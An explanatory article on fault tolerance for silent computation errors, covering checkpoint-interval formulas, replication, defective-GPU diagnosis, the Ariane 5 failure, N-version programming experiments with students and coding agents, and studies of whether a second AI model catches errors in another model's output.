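Checking is hardest when nobody can change the program or redesign the hardware, and there is no budget for a second machine. The operator can then only replay an occasional sample of the work on another machine in the fleet, and this will seldom catch rare errors.

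## Deciding how often to check and how to recover

After a check detects an error, the system has to return to a state from before the error occurred. This is fairly simple after a crash, because a crashed process stops at once and saves nothing more. After a silent error, the program keeps computing with the wrong value, passes it to other processes and may write it into the next checkpoint. The longer the error goes unnoticed, the more work is lost and the fewer checkpoints are usable.

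### How a late alarm spoils checkpoints

Monitoring the training loss often detects errors late. When Zheng and colleagues injected errors into training jobs, this method caught only 16% of them, on average 127 steps after the error. They estimated that a defective GPU would spoil about one checkpoint before anyone noticed if its errors visibly changed the loss about once in 100 steps, and ten or more if they did so once in 10,000 steps.

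Dongarra and colleagues see three problems with keeping several old checkpoints and returning to the newest correct one after an error. Each checkpoint may take up several terabytes, and all of them may be corrupt, in which case the job has to start again. The most serious problem, in their view, is that nobody knows when the error happened, and therefore which checkpoint to return to.

Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2013), in *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing*, calculated the risk that every saved checkpoint is corrupt. In their example, a machine has an error every 8.8 hours, detects it 17.5 minutes later on average and keeps its last three checkpoints during a job with ten days of work. If saving a checkpoint takes ten minutes, the most efficient interval between checkpoints is about 100 minutes, and the risk of having to restart the job from the beginning is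 1 in 2,617. If saving takes one minute, the most efficient interval falls below 35 minutes, but the risk rises to about one in two. The three checkpoints then cover little more than an hour and a half instead of five hours, so an error is more likely to go undetected until all three are corrupt.

Systems that save very often are more exposed to silent errors. *PHOENIX* copies the optimiser's state into a neighbouring machine's memory at every training step, so a spare machine can replace a failed one with little lost work. Its tests used node failures, which the system can detect, but a silent error could reach the neighbour's copy within one step.

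To avoid saving a corrupted state, a program can run a check immediately before each checkpoint and save only if the check passes. If the check fails, the error must have happened since the previous checkpoint, so the program can return to that one and never needs an older one. This is guaranteed only if the check catches every error and the state is saved correctly. AEGIS checks only a sample of operations, so operators who rely on it should still keep some older checkpoints.

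### The best interval between checkpoints

Frequent checkpoints take up time, while infrequent ones mean that the job loses more work after an error. Let T be the time from one checkpoint to the next, including the time C that it takes to save. Let M be the mean time between crashes. Saving takes up a share C/T of the time. A crash comes halfway through the interval on average and loses T/2 of work, once every M, so crashes take up a share T/(2M). The total is

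C/T + T/(2M).

The product of these two terms does not depend on T, so their sum is smallest when they are equal, at

T = √(2CM).

For silent errors, M is the mean time between errors, and a check that takes time V comes before each checkpoint. The check finds an error only at the end of the interval, so the program loses the whole interval instead of half of it. The total becomes

(C + V)/T + T/M,

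and the best interval is

T = √((C + V)M).

Dongarra and colleagues derive both formulas and give the same reason for the missing factor of 2. J. W. Young introduced the crash formula in 1974. Aupy and colleagues confirm it and show that it also holds when errors are detected late, provided that the operator can identify the last correct checkpoint. This is because the delay adds the same loss to every error, whatever the interval. Both formulas are approximations that apply when M is much longer than the interval and the restart time.

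Suppose that saving takes 60 seconds, checking takes 30 seconds and a silent error occurs once a day, or every 86,400 seconds. Then

T = √(90 × 86,400) ≈ 2,789 seconds,

or about 46 minutes. Saving and checking take up 3.2% of the time and repeated work another 3.2%, for a total of about 6.5%. If crashes were the only problem, the best interval would be 54 minutes and the total 3.7%.

The interval does not have to be exact. Doubling or halving it raises the total from 6.5% to 8.1%. Because T depends on the square root of M, an estimate of M that is four times too high or too low has the same effect. This tolerance is useful because operators know the rate of silent errors only roughly.

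Real jobs have both crashes and silent errors. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SPARe*, put the failure rate in Meta's Llama 3 training at about four interruptions a day per 1,000 eight-GPU servers. At that rate, the 60-day job on 10,000 GPUs would have five interruptions a day, compared with one detected incident of silent corruption every eight days. With C = 60 seconds, the crash formula gives an interval of 24 minutes.

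A 30-second check before every one of these checkpoints would take 2.1% of the time, and work lost to silent errors would add 0.2%. Checking before every third checkpoint would reduce the total from 2.3% to 1.3%. The operator would then have to keep two checkpoints, the newest to recover from crashes and the last verified one to recover from silent errors.

### Checking more often than saving

If a check is quick, the program can run several between checkpoints. Dongarra and colleagues give an example with three equally spaced checks, the last just before the checkpoint. An error in the first third of the interval loses a third of the work, one in the second third loses two-thirds, and one in the last third loses all of it. The average loss is two-thirds of the interval, compared with the whole interval for a single check.

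Whether it is worth checking more than once per checkpoint depends on V, the time a check takes. If a checkpoint takes C = 60 seconds, V is 30 seconds and there is one error a day, a second check saves as much time as it uses, so the total overhead stays at 6.5%. If V is three seconds, the overhead is 5.4% with one check per checkpoint and 4.6% with four or five.

Altenbernd and colleagues go further and check every training step, so an alarm means repeating only the latest step. Their detector slowed training by about 1%, while each injected fault that went undetected set training back by 30 to 40 steps. At 35 steps per fault, the detector saves time if faults occur more than once every 3,500 steps. A job with ten-second steps and one incident every eight days runs about 70,000 steps per incident, so the detector would use the equivalent of 700 steps to save 35. The better argument for using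 it is that some cases are much worse than average, such as a GPU that goes wrong repeatedly or a run that ends with a useless model.

### Rolling back or outvoting the error

Duplication and triplication can both provide the check before a checkpoint. *Identifying the right replication level to detect and correct silent errors* (Benoit, Cavelan and colleagues, 2017) models both for large scientific programs, and *Coping with silent and fail-stop errors at scale* (Benoit, Cavelan and colleagues, 2017) adds crashes. With two copies, the program returns to the last checkpoint if they disagree. With three, it continues if two agree and otherwise rolls back. The program saves the state of just one copy, so extra copies do not make checkpoints slower.

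The third copy takes processors away from useful work. If a program divides perfectly among processors, a machine of fixed size runs it 1.5 times as fast with two copies as with three, not counting rollbacks. Triplication is therefore faster only when rollbacks slow the duplicated program by a factor of more than 1.5.

A simplified version of the model shows how high the error rate has to be. Suppose that saving and restoring a checkpoint each take 60 seconds and comparing the copies takes 30 seconds. Each attempt at W seconds of work then takes W + 90 seconds, whether it ends in a checkpoint or a rollback. If errors are random, an attempt succeeds with probability e^(−W/M), so the program needs e^(W/M) attempts on average and slows down by a factor of

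(1 + 90/W) × e^(W/M).

With the best choice of W, this factor reaches 1.5 when M is about 33 minutes. Duplication with rollback is faster if errors anywhere on the machine are less frequent than that. AEGIS detected one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours. At that rate, a cluster would need about 3.5 million GPUs to have an incident every 33 minutes.

Other hardware could have far more errors. Benoit and colleagues cite a projection that a processor without extra protection could have an undetected error every 200,000 hours. Ten million such devices would have one every 72 seconds, and a third copy would be worthwhile from about 365,000 devices. The same projection gives 20 errors per billion hours for processors with much stronger protection. Ten million of those would have one error every five hours, so two copies would be better than three.

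These thresholds ignore the time that triplication spends on its own checks and checkpoints, which makes them slightly too favourable to the third copy. They also assume perfect division of the work, which makes them too unfavourable. Benoit and colleagues use Amdahl's law, which gives the speed-up on P processors as

S(P) = 1 / (α + (1 − α)/P),

where α is the share of the program that cannot run in parallel. Take 300,000 processors and α = 1/100,000. Two copies with 150,000 processors each run 60,000 times as fast as one processor, and three copies with 100,000 each run 50,000 times as fast. The third copy now slows the program by a factor of only 1.2, so it pays once errors come more often than about every three hours.

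The result also depends on what the machine copies. Comparing the copies of each process separately tolerates more errors than comparing the final states of three whole programs, for the same reason that voting after each module tolerates more errors than voting only at the end.

The model assumes that a repeat will probably succeed. If one device has a permanent fault like core 59's, two copies could disagree after every rollback, and the operator couldn't tell which was wrong. A third run on another device would identify the wrong copy, and the operator needs it only while looking for the fault. An aircraft's flight computer may have no time for a rollback, so masking can be necessary even if errors are rare.

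### Replication on very large machines

Replication can also reduce the time lost to crashes. Fiala and colleagues reproduce estimates from Sandia National Laboratories for a job with 168 hours of work, on nodes that each fail once in five years:

| Nodes | Useful work | Repeating lost work and restarting | Saving checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 96% | 3% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 92% | 1% | 7% |
| 10,000 | 75% | 10% | 15% |
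| 100,000 | 35% | 45% | 20% |

On 100,000 nodes, some node fails every 26 minutes on average. If every node has a duplicate, the job continues until a node and its duplicate have both failed. According to the Sandia study, duplication reduces repeated work and restarts to about 1% of the job's time, but it requires 200,000 nodes and four times as many messages.

Fiala and colleagues conclude that replication is the better use of a large machine once repeated work and restarts take more than 50% of the time. The 100,000-node job, at 45%, is just under that threshold. A job with 5,000 hours of work on nodes that fail once a year spends 5% of its time on useful work and 90% on repeated work and restarts. They also cite a projection that three copies would be the most efficient option at a million cores, in which case protection against silent errors would require no additional hardware.

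These estimates come from models that reflect the systems of their time. More than half of the lost time in the 100,000-node job comes from restarting and repeating work. Newer systems such as *PHOENIX* are designed to reduce that loss by keeping recent state in memory and spare machines ready.

Replication becomes worth considering if restarts become slow again. Lee and colleagues expect slow restarts on clusters of several hundred thousand GPUs, because setting up communication between all the GPUs takes longer as their number grows. Extrapolating from Llama 3, they estimate a failure every five minutes on 600,000 GPUs, and they assume a full restart takes an hour.

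Large training jobs usually divide their GPUs into groups. Each group holds a complete copy of the model and computes gradients for its own share of the data. Every step needs the gradients for all the shares, so the loss of one group normally stops the job. Plain replication with three copies of each share makes every group compute three shares per step, which takes three times as long.

SPARe also gives each group several shares but makes it compute only the first until a group fails. After that, each surviving group computes two shares per step, and a controller reorders the shares so that the surviving groups still cover all the data. With 600 groups, two shares per step can be enough until half the groups have failed. If each group holds 20 shares, the job survives 426 failures on average before some share has no copy left, and its steps take 2.8 times as long on average, compared with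 20 times for plain replication.

In simulations with 200, 600 and 1,000 groups, SPARe reduced training time by 52%, 42% and 40% compared with the best plain replication, which used three copies. With 600 groups, plain replication took 4.27 times as long as a job without failures, and SPARe took 2.49 times as long. With checkpoints alone, the job completed only a few steps. But with two copies, SPARe was slower than plain replication.

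Lee and colleagues ran each simulation three times and have not tested SPARe on a real cluster of this size. The size of the gain depends on the hour-long restart, since SPARe works by avoiding restarts. SPARe handles only node failures that stop a GPU from responding. It treats a GPU that returns a wrong gradient as healthy and does not compare gradients, so it would need a separate check for silent corruption.

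### Finding the defective GPU

Rollback restores the model but leaves the defective GPU in the cluster, where it can corrupt training again. SDCHunter, ByteDance's diagnosis system, first finds a suspect group of machines so training can resume and then looks for the defective GPU within that group.

SDCHunter searches for faulty hardware after an alert, such as a jump in the loss or an unexplained crash. It reloads a checkpoint and compares hashes from two halves of the cluster that train on the same data. Each half contains several groups, and each group is a pipeline of stages. The hashes cover the numbers that pass from one stage to the next. Because ByteDance's training is deterministic, healthy hardware produces identical hashes. The operator removes the group whose hashes differ, and the job continues on the other machines from the latest verified checkpoint.

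The suspect group and a healthy one then replay the problematic step away from the main job. This time, SDCHunter compares hashes of every intermediate result. The first mismatch shows which kernel went wrong and on which GPU. Engineers confirm the fault by running hardware diagnostics and replaying the recorded workload many times.

The search has two phases because detailed comparison is slow. In one measurement, hashing only the data that GPUs exchange increased training time by 4.3%, hashing every layer's output by 37%, and hashing every kernel's output by 684%. A full comparison across thousands of GPUs would therefore keep the whole cluster busy for days, while a comparison within one group affects few machines.

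Zheng and colleagues report 40 incidents and 40 defective GPUs found. Training resumed within an hour, and finding the GPU took less than another hour, down from several days. In tests with injected errors, SDCHunter caught 91% of them, on average three steps after the error.

Engineers could instead rerun the job and wait for the loss to go wrong again. A fault that visibly changes the loss in a fraction p of the steps takes about 1/p steps on average to show up, so a fault that is ten times rarer takes ten times as much computation to find. Zheng and colleagues estimate that the search uses 0.029% of the computation of a full training run if the fault appears in every step, 2.9% if it appears once in 100 steps and 29% if it appears once in 1,000. In the same estimates, repeating the spoiled training takes at most 1.5%, so a rare fault takes more computation to find than the training it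 spoiled takes to repeat.

SDCHunter needs fewer steps because a hash changes even when an error is too small to affect the loss. But the error still has to recur during the replay. The first phase replays fewer than 100 steps, so a fault that causes an error in one step out of 10,000 has about a 1% chance of appearing in them. Some of ByteDance's defective GPUs gave a wrong result in one replay out of 100 million. The one-hour diagnosis is hard to reconcile with faults that rare, unless other evidence had already pointed to those GPUs.

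Hash checks can also run during normal training. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), on a family of language models, describes hash checks that caught silent corruption from defective GPUs. Engineers isolated the GPUs, and training continued through a short correction period. The same checks exposed software bugs, including data races, in which the result depends on which thread finishes first. Because a mismatch can come from software or hardware, an operator should replay the work on the suspect GPU before sending it for repair.

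## When redundant copies make the same mistake

Comparing copies can expose a defective GPU, but copies that contain the same design fault can agree on a wrong result or all stop at the same moment. The European rocket Ariane 5 was lost this way on its first flight, on 4 June 1996.

### Two units with the same software

*Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, 1996) traces the loss of the rocket to its two inertial reference systems, which measured its orientation and movement. The two systems had identical hardware and software. One was active, and the other ran alongside it, ready to take over if the main computer detected a failure.

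About 37 seconds after the ignition sequence began, the spare's software tried to convert a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which can hold values only up to 32,767. The number was too large, and the processor shut down. The active unit failed the same way about 0.05 seconds later and sent out diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and the rocket turned so sharply that it broke up.

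The software came from Ariane 4, whose horizontal velocity built up five times more slowly than Ariane 5's. The calculation helped align the unit before launch and had no use on Ariane 5 after lift-off. Engineers had identified seven variables that might cause this kind of error. They protected four and left three unprotected to limit the processor's workload, reasoning that those three values could not become too large. Nobody tested the units with Ariane 5's trajectory, because the specification did not include it.

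A third identical unit would have shut down too. The specification required the processor to stop after any such error, a rule the Board attributes to a habit of considering only random hardware failures. Switching to a spare makes sense for random failures, but here the rule shut down two units with no hardware fault. The Board recommended that such units keep sending their best estimates.

### Several programs or one tested result

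In the 1970s, engineers proposed two remedies for design faults. One was N-version programming, which Liming Chen and Algirdas Avižienis introduced in 1978. Separate teams write N programs from the same specification, all the programs run on the same input, and a voter takes the majority result.

Brian Randell's recovery block contains a main program, at least one alternative program and an acceptance test. The computer saves its state, runs the main program and tests the result. If the result fails the test, the computer restores the saved state and runs the alternative. For a sorting program, the alternative could be a slower but simpler method.

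*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) compares N-version programming to replicated hardware and recovery blocks to a standby spare. N-version programming doesn't require knowing what a correct result looks like, but it always runs every program. A recovery block usually runs only one program and a test, so it takes less computation if the test is simple. However, it needs time to run the alternative if the first result fails the test, and it lets through any wrong result that passes. Good tests exist for sorting and matrix products, but for many programs nobody knows a test much simpler than the program itself.

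On Ariane 5, the software detected the failed conversion. A recovery block could then have continued without the alignment value, which the rocket no longer needed.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Voting among programs works as well as TMR does in hardware only if the programs fail independently. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently.

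Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program reads radar points, works out 15 conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students could consult any reference book but could not discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The tests were different for each program because a common set could have filtered out shared faults.

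Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs. They counted a failure if a program crashed or if any of its 241 true-or-false outputs differed from those of a thoroughly tested reference program. Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1%. However, the failures often coincided:

| Programs failing on the same input | Number of inputs |
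|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

At least two programs failed on the same input in 1,255 cases. If the programs had failed independently, this would have happened about 127 times, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The difference is about 100 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence.

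By the same counts, a majority vote among three programs would have failed on about 37 inputs, averaged over all 2,925 possible groups, compared with 702 for the average single program. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about one. Voting would therefore have cut failures by a factor of 19, but a designer who assumed independence would have expected a factor of several hundred.

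Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which involved more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0° or 180°, and more than one student forgot the case of 180°. This fault made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did. Programs with the same fault did not always fail on the same inputs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, and rounding can make that comparison wrong in borderline cases. Each of their programs failed between 71 and 206 times for this reason, but the fault made more than one program fail on the same input only eight times.

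### The dispute over the experiment

Avižienis and three of his former students at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), criticised the experiment for years. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson quote and answer these objections.

The critics argued that a more rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted. Knight and Leveson replied that nobody had shown this by experiment, and that their programs had failed less often than any UCLA programs with published failure rates. They conceded that one of the UCLA studies may have used unusually difficult inputs.

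The critics also pointed to their own study of six programs in six languages, in which only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical. But that study counted faults in the code, while how well voting works depends on how often programs fail on the same input. Its 64-page specification also prescribed the algorithms in detail, which limited how much the programs could differ.

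The best evidence against the critics is a later NASA study of 20 programs from four universities. Its development method was close to UCLA's, and one of the critics, John Kelly, took part. The results also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. Even so, the average group of three programs failed on 0.02% of inputs, compared with 0.6% for the average single program, so voting was again very useful.

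Another critic, Mark Joseph, objected to the definition of failure. If two programs out of three fail with different wrong outputs, the voter finds no majority and can raise an alarm instead of passing on a wrong result. Knight and Leveson answered that a system that produces no result has also failed. The right definition depends on whether the system can stop safely. On the Airbus A310, two different programs control the slats and flaps, and the system disconnects if they disagree for too long, because the crew can land without it. Ariane 5 could not safely shut down its guidance system because it needed guidance to fly.

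Knight and Leveson tested one small problem and concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts. Their critics suggested that they had claimed more, but they did not conclude that the method doesn't work.

### Why separate teams fail on the same inputs

Eckhardt and Lee explain how failures can coincide even if the teams never communicate. Let θ(x) be the share of all programmers whose program would fail on input x. If two programmers are chosen at random, both of their programs fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the probability that both fail is

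E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ),

where p is the average of θ, the failure probability of a typical program, and Var(θ) is its variance. The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Otherwise, the programs fail together more often than independence predicts.

Suppose 5% of inputs are difficult, a fifth of programmers get each difficult input wrong, and every programmer gets the other inputs right. A typical program fails on 0.05 × 0.2 = 1% of inputs. Two programs fail together on 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.2% of inputs, which is 20 times the 0.01% expected if failures were independent.

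### Correlation and the effective number of judgments

The same effect can be expressed as a correlation r, which is 0 for independent failures and 1 for copies that always fail together. If two copies each fail with probability p, the probability that both fail is

p² + r p(1 − p).

With p = 0.01 and r = 0, this is 0.0001, or one in 10,000. With r = 0.2, it is

0.0001 + 0.2 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.00208,

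or about one in 480. The second copy then reduces the risk by a factor of about 5 instead of 100. The example with difficult inputs has a correlation of 0.19.

When p is small, the second term is close to r × p, so even a small correlation matters if it is larger than p. The average correlation calculated from Knight and Leveson's counts is only about 0.018, but the average program failed with probability 0.0007, so the joint failure rate was about 26 times p².

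A related formula applies to larger groups. If n judgments each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation r, the variance of their average is σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. Independent judgments would need only

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

members to achieve the same variance. With r = 0.2, three judgments are worth 2.1 independent ones, ten are worth 3.6, and 100 are worth 4.8. No number of judgments can be worth more than 1/r, in this case five.

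This effective number describes the accuracy of an average, so it is only a rough guide to how often a majority will be wrong. Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation could measure this risk. In the example where a fifth of programmers fail on each difficult input, a majority of three programs fails on 0.52% of inputs, a majority of five on 0.29% and a majority of nine on 0.1%. Suppose instead that everyone fails on the same 0.2% of inputs, and that 0.8% of programmers fail on each of the others. Each program's failure probability and the correlation between programs are almost the same as before, but a majority of three fails on 0.22% of inputs, and adding more programs cannot bring this below 0.2%. On any input that most programmers get wrong, extra programs make a wrong majority more likely.

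### Repeating the experiment with coding agents

Language models have made it much easier to produce many versions of a program. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with coding agents, which are language models with software that lets them write and run programs. They gave the original specification to five agent systems with 23 models and asked each combination for three programs, one each in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 acceptance tests.

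The table compares the two experiments. Each used a million random inputs.

| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per program | 702 | 387 |
| Inputs on which at least two programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, if failures were independent | 127 | 115 |
| Average failures for a majority of three | 37 | 131 |

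The agents' programs failed less often than the students' programs, but voting helped them much less. It cut the average number of failures by a factor of 3 for the agents and 19 for the students. Much of the agents' gain came from outvoting one bad program, which failed on 10,469 inputs. Without it, a single program would have averaged 173 failures, not far above the 131 for a majority of three.

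The numbers of matching pairs imply that 16 of the 21 programs that ever failed did so on exactly the same inputs, apparently 419. If so, the correlation was at least 0.11, about six times as high as in 1986.

Most of these failures came from a geometry mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle, many of the programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 1), the circle through all three has a radius of 2.5, but the smallest circle that contains them has a radius of 2. A program with this fault would wrongly report that the points do not fit inside a circle of radius 2.2.

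Ron and colleagues attribute most of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. The circle mistake seems to be a case of difficulty, since a program can use the wrong circle even when the specification is unambiguous. Ron and colleagues also acknowledge that the models' training data overlaps. That data may include the specification itself, which has been public for decades.

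Ron and colleagues conclude that N-version programming with agents is useful. In their experiment, 68% of the groups of three programs never failed, but 56% of the single programs also never failed. The experiment covers only one problem, and each combination of agent, model and language produced only one program, so another run could give different numbers.

### What diversity costs and which kinds help

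Shape of Code puts the cost of N independent versions at about N times the cost of one. Coding agents reduce the cost of writing them, but every version still has to run on each input, and someone has to update them all when the specification changes. Voting can also limit diversity, because if the voter compares intermediate results, every version has to calculate the same intermediate values, usually in the same order.

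Using separate teams, the most obvious form of diversity, did not prevent common faults in Knight and Leveson's 1986 study. All the common faults they identified in their preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities. Faults made by a programmer with more than ten years of professional experience caused failures on the same inputs as faults made by a student with none.

Using different programming languages helped only a little in the 2026 experiment. Among pairs in which both programs had failures, 55% of different-language pairs failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 63% of same-language pairs. Using different agent systems had a similar effect, with 55% for different systems and 65% for the same one. But 32% of the pairs from different systems showed no positive correlation between their failures, compared with 12% from the same system, so mixing systems helped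 somewhat.

Requiring different algorithms has a stronger theoretical basis. In 1989, Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to teams that use different methods. If inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, the two programs can fail together even less often than they would if their failures were independent. A designer has to choose the methods deliberately to get this benefit. For the circle problem, one program could use a geometric formula and another could search numerically for the best centre, which would avoid the formula that so many agents got wrong. The experiments give little direct evidence of how much this helps, because most left the choice of algorithm to the programmers or prescribed one for everybody.

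Data diversity means running the same program on different forms of the same input. For example, rotating all the radar points does not change whether they fit inside a circle. Running the program on the rotated points could reveal a fault that depends on rounding in borderline cases, but it would not correct the circle mistake, because the program would make it again.

Different specifications could help when the specification is wrong. In one study that Knight and Leveson cite, two groups wrote separate formal specifications and compared them, which revealed mistakes before anyone wrote a program. Kelly and Avižienis had programmers work from three specifications in different languages, all written by the same author. The average program failed on 27% of test inputs and the average group of three failed on 20%, so voting helped only slightly, although the inputs may have been chosen to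 be difficult. On Ariane 5, a second team with the same specification would also have lacked the new trajectory and had to follow the same rule to shut the computer down after an error.

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, find clear evidence that diversity gives some gain in reliability but no agreement on how much. The gain is especially hard to measure where reliability matters most. Aviation regulators allow a catastrophic failure about once in a billion hours. Two programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours would fail together once in ten billion hours if their failures were independent, which meets that limit. A correlation of 0.0001 between their failures would put them slightly over the limit. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments cannot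 justify assuming independence at such levels. A billion hours is more than 100,000 years, so no test could run long enough to show that the correlation was small enough.

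## Having a second model review AI output

In the 2026 repeat of the N-version experiment, many coding agents used the wrong circle, and a reviewer that made the same geometry mistake would have approved their programs. A second model's review is useful only if that model can find errors and does not make too many of the same mistakes as the author. Some arrangements separate the reviewer from the author more than others.

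### From the same session to a panel of models

The simplest arrangement is to ask the model that wrote the output to check it in the same session. The model's input still includes the whole conversation, with any wrong assumption it made while writing, so the review may start from that assumption too.

A fresh session of the same model can review the output without seeing the earlier conversation. It receives only the output, or the output and the original request. But it has the same weights, so if the model has learned the wrong behaviour for a library function, both sessions are likely to get it wrong. Similarly, a second run on core 59 repeated the error.

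A different model has different weights and, if another company made it, partly different training. The two models are still not fully independent, because companies train their models on much of the same public text. Several models can also vote, which removes dependence on any single reviewer but doesn't correct errors that most of them share.

### Nine hundred review sessions

An October 2026 preprint, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), compares most of these arrangements directly. The study used 30 artifacts in Korean, ten each of Python code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts. According to the run logs, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote them all and then, in separate sessions, planted five errors in each, such as wrong facts, contradictions and missing functions, for a total of 150 known errors.

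Song tested ten review conditions, four with Opus 4.6 and six with outside models, and ran each condition three times on every artifact, for 900 sessions. A program matched the reviewers' findings to the planted errors. The table gives precision (the share of findings that matched a planted error), recall (the share of planted errors found) and the F1 score, which combines the two.

| Reviewer | Material | Precision | Recall | F1 |
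|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Output and request | 28.6% | 38.4% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | Output only | 27.5% | 39.8% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Output only | 29.2% | 29.3% | 29.0% |
| Opus 4.6, fresh session | Output only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Opus 4.6, same session | Whole conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Output only | 34.2% | 23.9% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Output and request | 30.6% | 24.9% | 26.8% |
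| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Output and request | 35.1% | 20.0% | 24.0% |
| Opus 4.6, fresh session | Output and request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Opus 4.6, second review in the same session | Whole conversation | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

Song compared each condition with the fresh session that saw only the output. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the second review in the same session was significantly different, and it was worse. The study therefore does not show that one outside review is better than one fresh same-model review, or that one review in a fresh session is better than one in the original session. The weakest outside model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored no higher than same-session review, so using a different model did not make up for lower capability.

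Pairs of reviews gave a clearer result. In the first run, the fresh Opus 4.6 review matched 56 planted errors and GPT-5.4, which also saw only the output, matched 64. They had 35 in common, so together they matched

56 + 64 − 35 = 85

of the 150 errors, or 56.7%. Two fresh Opus 4.6 reviews matched 64, or 42.7%. The difference of 14 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of about 7 to 22.

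However, GPT-5.4 alone matched as many errors as the two Opus 4.6 reviews together, so the mixed pair may have done better because it included a stronger reviewer. Song tested this by comparing the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews on the 29 artifacts where no session had failed. The mixed pair matched 82 of 145 errors and the GPT-5.4 pair matched 76, which is not a significant difference. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the share of errors matched from 56.7% to only 58.0%.

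The 56.7% is also the highest of several possible results. The three fresh Opus 4.6 runs matched 56, 37 and 29 errors, and Song's headline pair uses the run that matched 56. Across all runs, mixed pairs matched between 44.7% and 56.7% of errors, and pairs of Opus 4.6 reviews matched between 30.0% and 42.7%. Every mixed pair therefore matched more errors than any Opus 4.6 pair, but the mixed pairs reuse the same few runs, so they are not independent confirmations.

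Which condition scored highest seemed to depend on the type of work. On tutorials, all six outside conditions scored higher than all four Opus 4.6 conditions, with F1 scores of 30% to 42% compared with 17% to 25%. On code, the fresh Opus 4.6 review scored highest, at 40.7%. Song did not test these differences for significance.

### False alarms and excluded runs

Roughly two-thirds to four-fifths of the findings in each condition matched no planted error. The true share of false alarms is probably lower, because the scoring also counted real but unplanted defects as false alarms. Nobody checked these findings by hand.

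Cross-model review also produced false alarms. A keyword search attributed 187 of the outside models' 1,995 unmatched findings to gaps in the reviewer's knowledge, mostly claims that a feature or tool did not exist. Severity labels did little to distinguish false alarms from correct findings, since the outside models labelled 55% of their false alarms "major" or "critical", compared with 70% of their correct findings.

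Song excluded 44 of the 900 sessions. Thirty were one complete run of same-session reviews. In that run, 92% of the findings appeared word for word in the script that created the result files, so Song could not confirm that they were the model's unedited output. The other 14 were calls to outside models that crashed, timed out or returned unreadable results. Counting those 14 calls as reviews that found nothing lowers GPT-5.4's best F1 score from 32.3% to 30.9%. The remaining Opus 4.6 records contain no raw output either, and Song describes them as unverified.

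Two features of the matching program could have favoured one side. It counted a finding as correct if it named the right line, even if it described a different problem. It also compared keywords with Korean descriptions, while 20 of the 30 fresh Opus 4.6 reviews in the first run were in English, so it may have missed some of their correct findings. GPT-5.4 ran as an agent that could read files in its working directory. Song has no record of which directory that was, so GPT-5.4 may have had access to the answer files, although none of its findings mentioned them.

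The study is a single-author preprint. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote the analysis scripts and drafted much of the text, and the second version corrects errors in the first. Song also repeated the two-review comparison on public data from an older benchmark, where the mixed pair found 0.5 percentage points more errors than two same-model reviews, with a confidence interval of −1.2 to 2.2. The results best support the view that an outside review can find errors that a same-model review misses, but it is uncertain how large the benefit is and how much of it comes from using a different model.

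### How often models share errors

Larger studies measure how often models make the same mistake, but don't ask them to review anything. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined over 350 models, using multiple-choice questions and a résumé-rating task. On Helm, a leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Choosing at random among the three wrong answers would give 33%. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

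Random choice is a low baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and would attract people too, so the differences between pairs of models are more informative. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. After adjusting for accuracy, two models from the same company agreed only 2 percentage points more often on Helm and 7 points more often on the Hugging Face leaderboard. Choosing a reviewer from another company may therefore remove only a small part of the overlap in errors.

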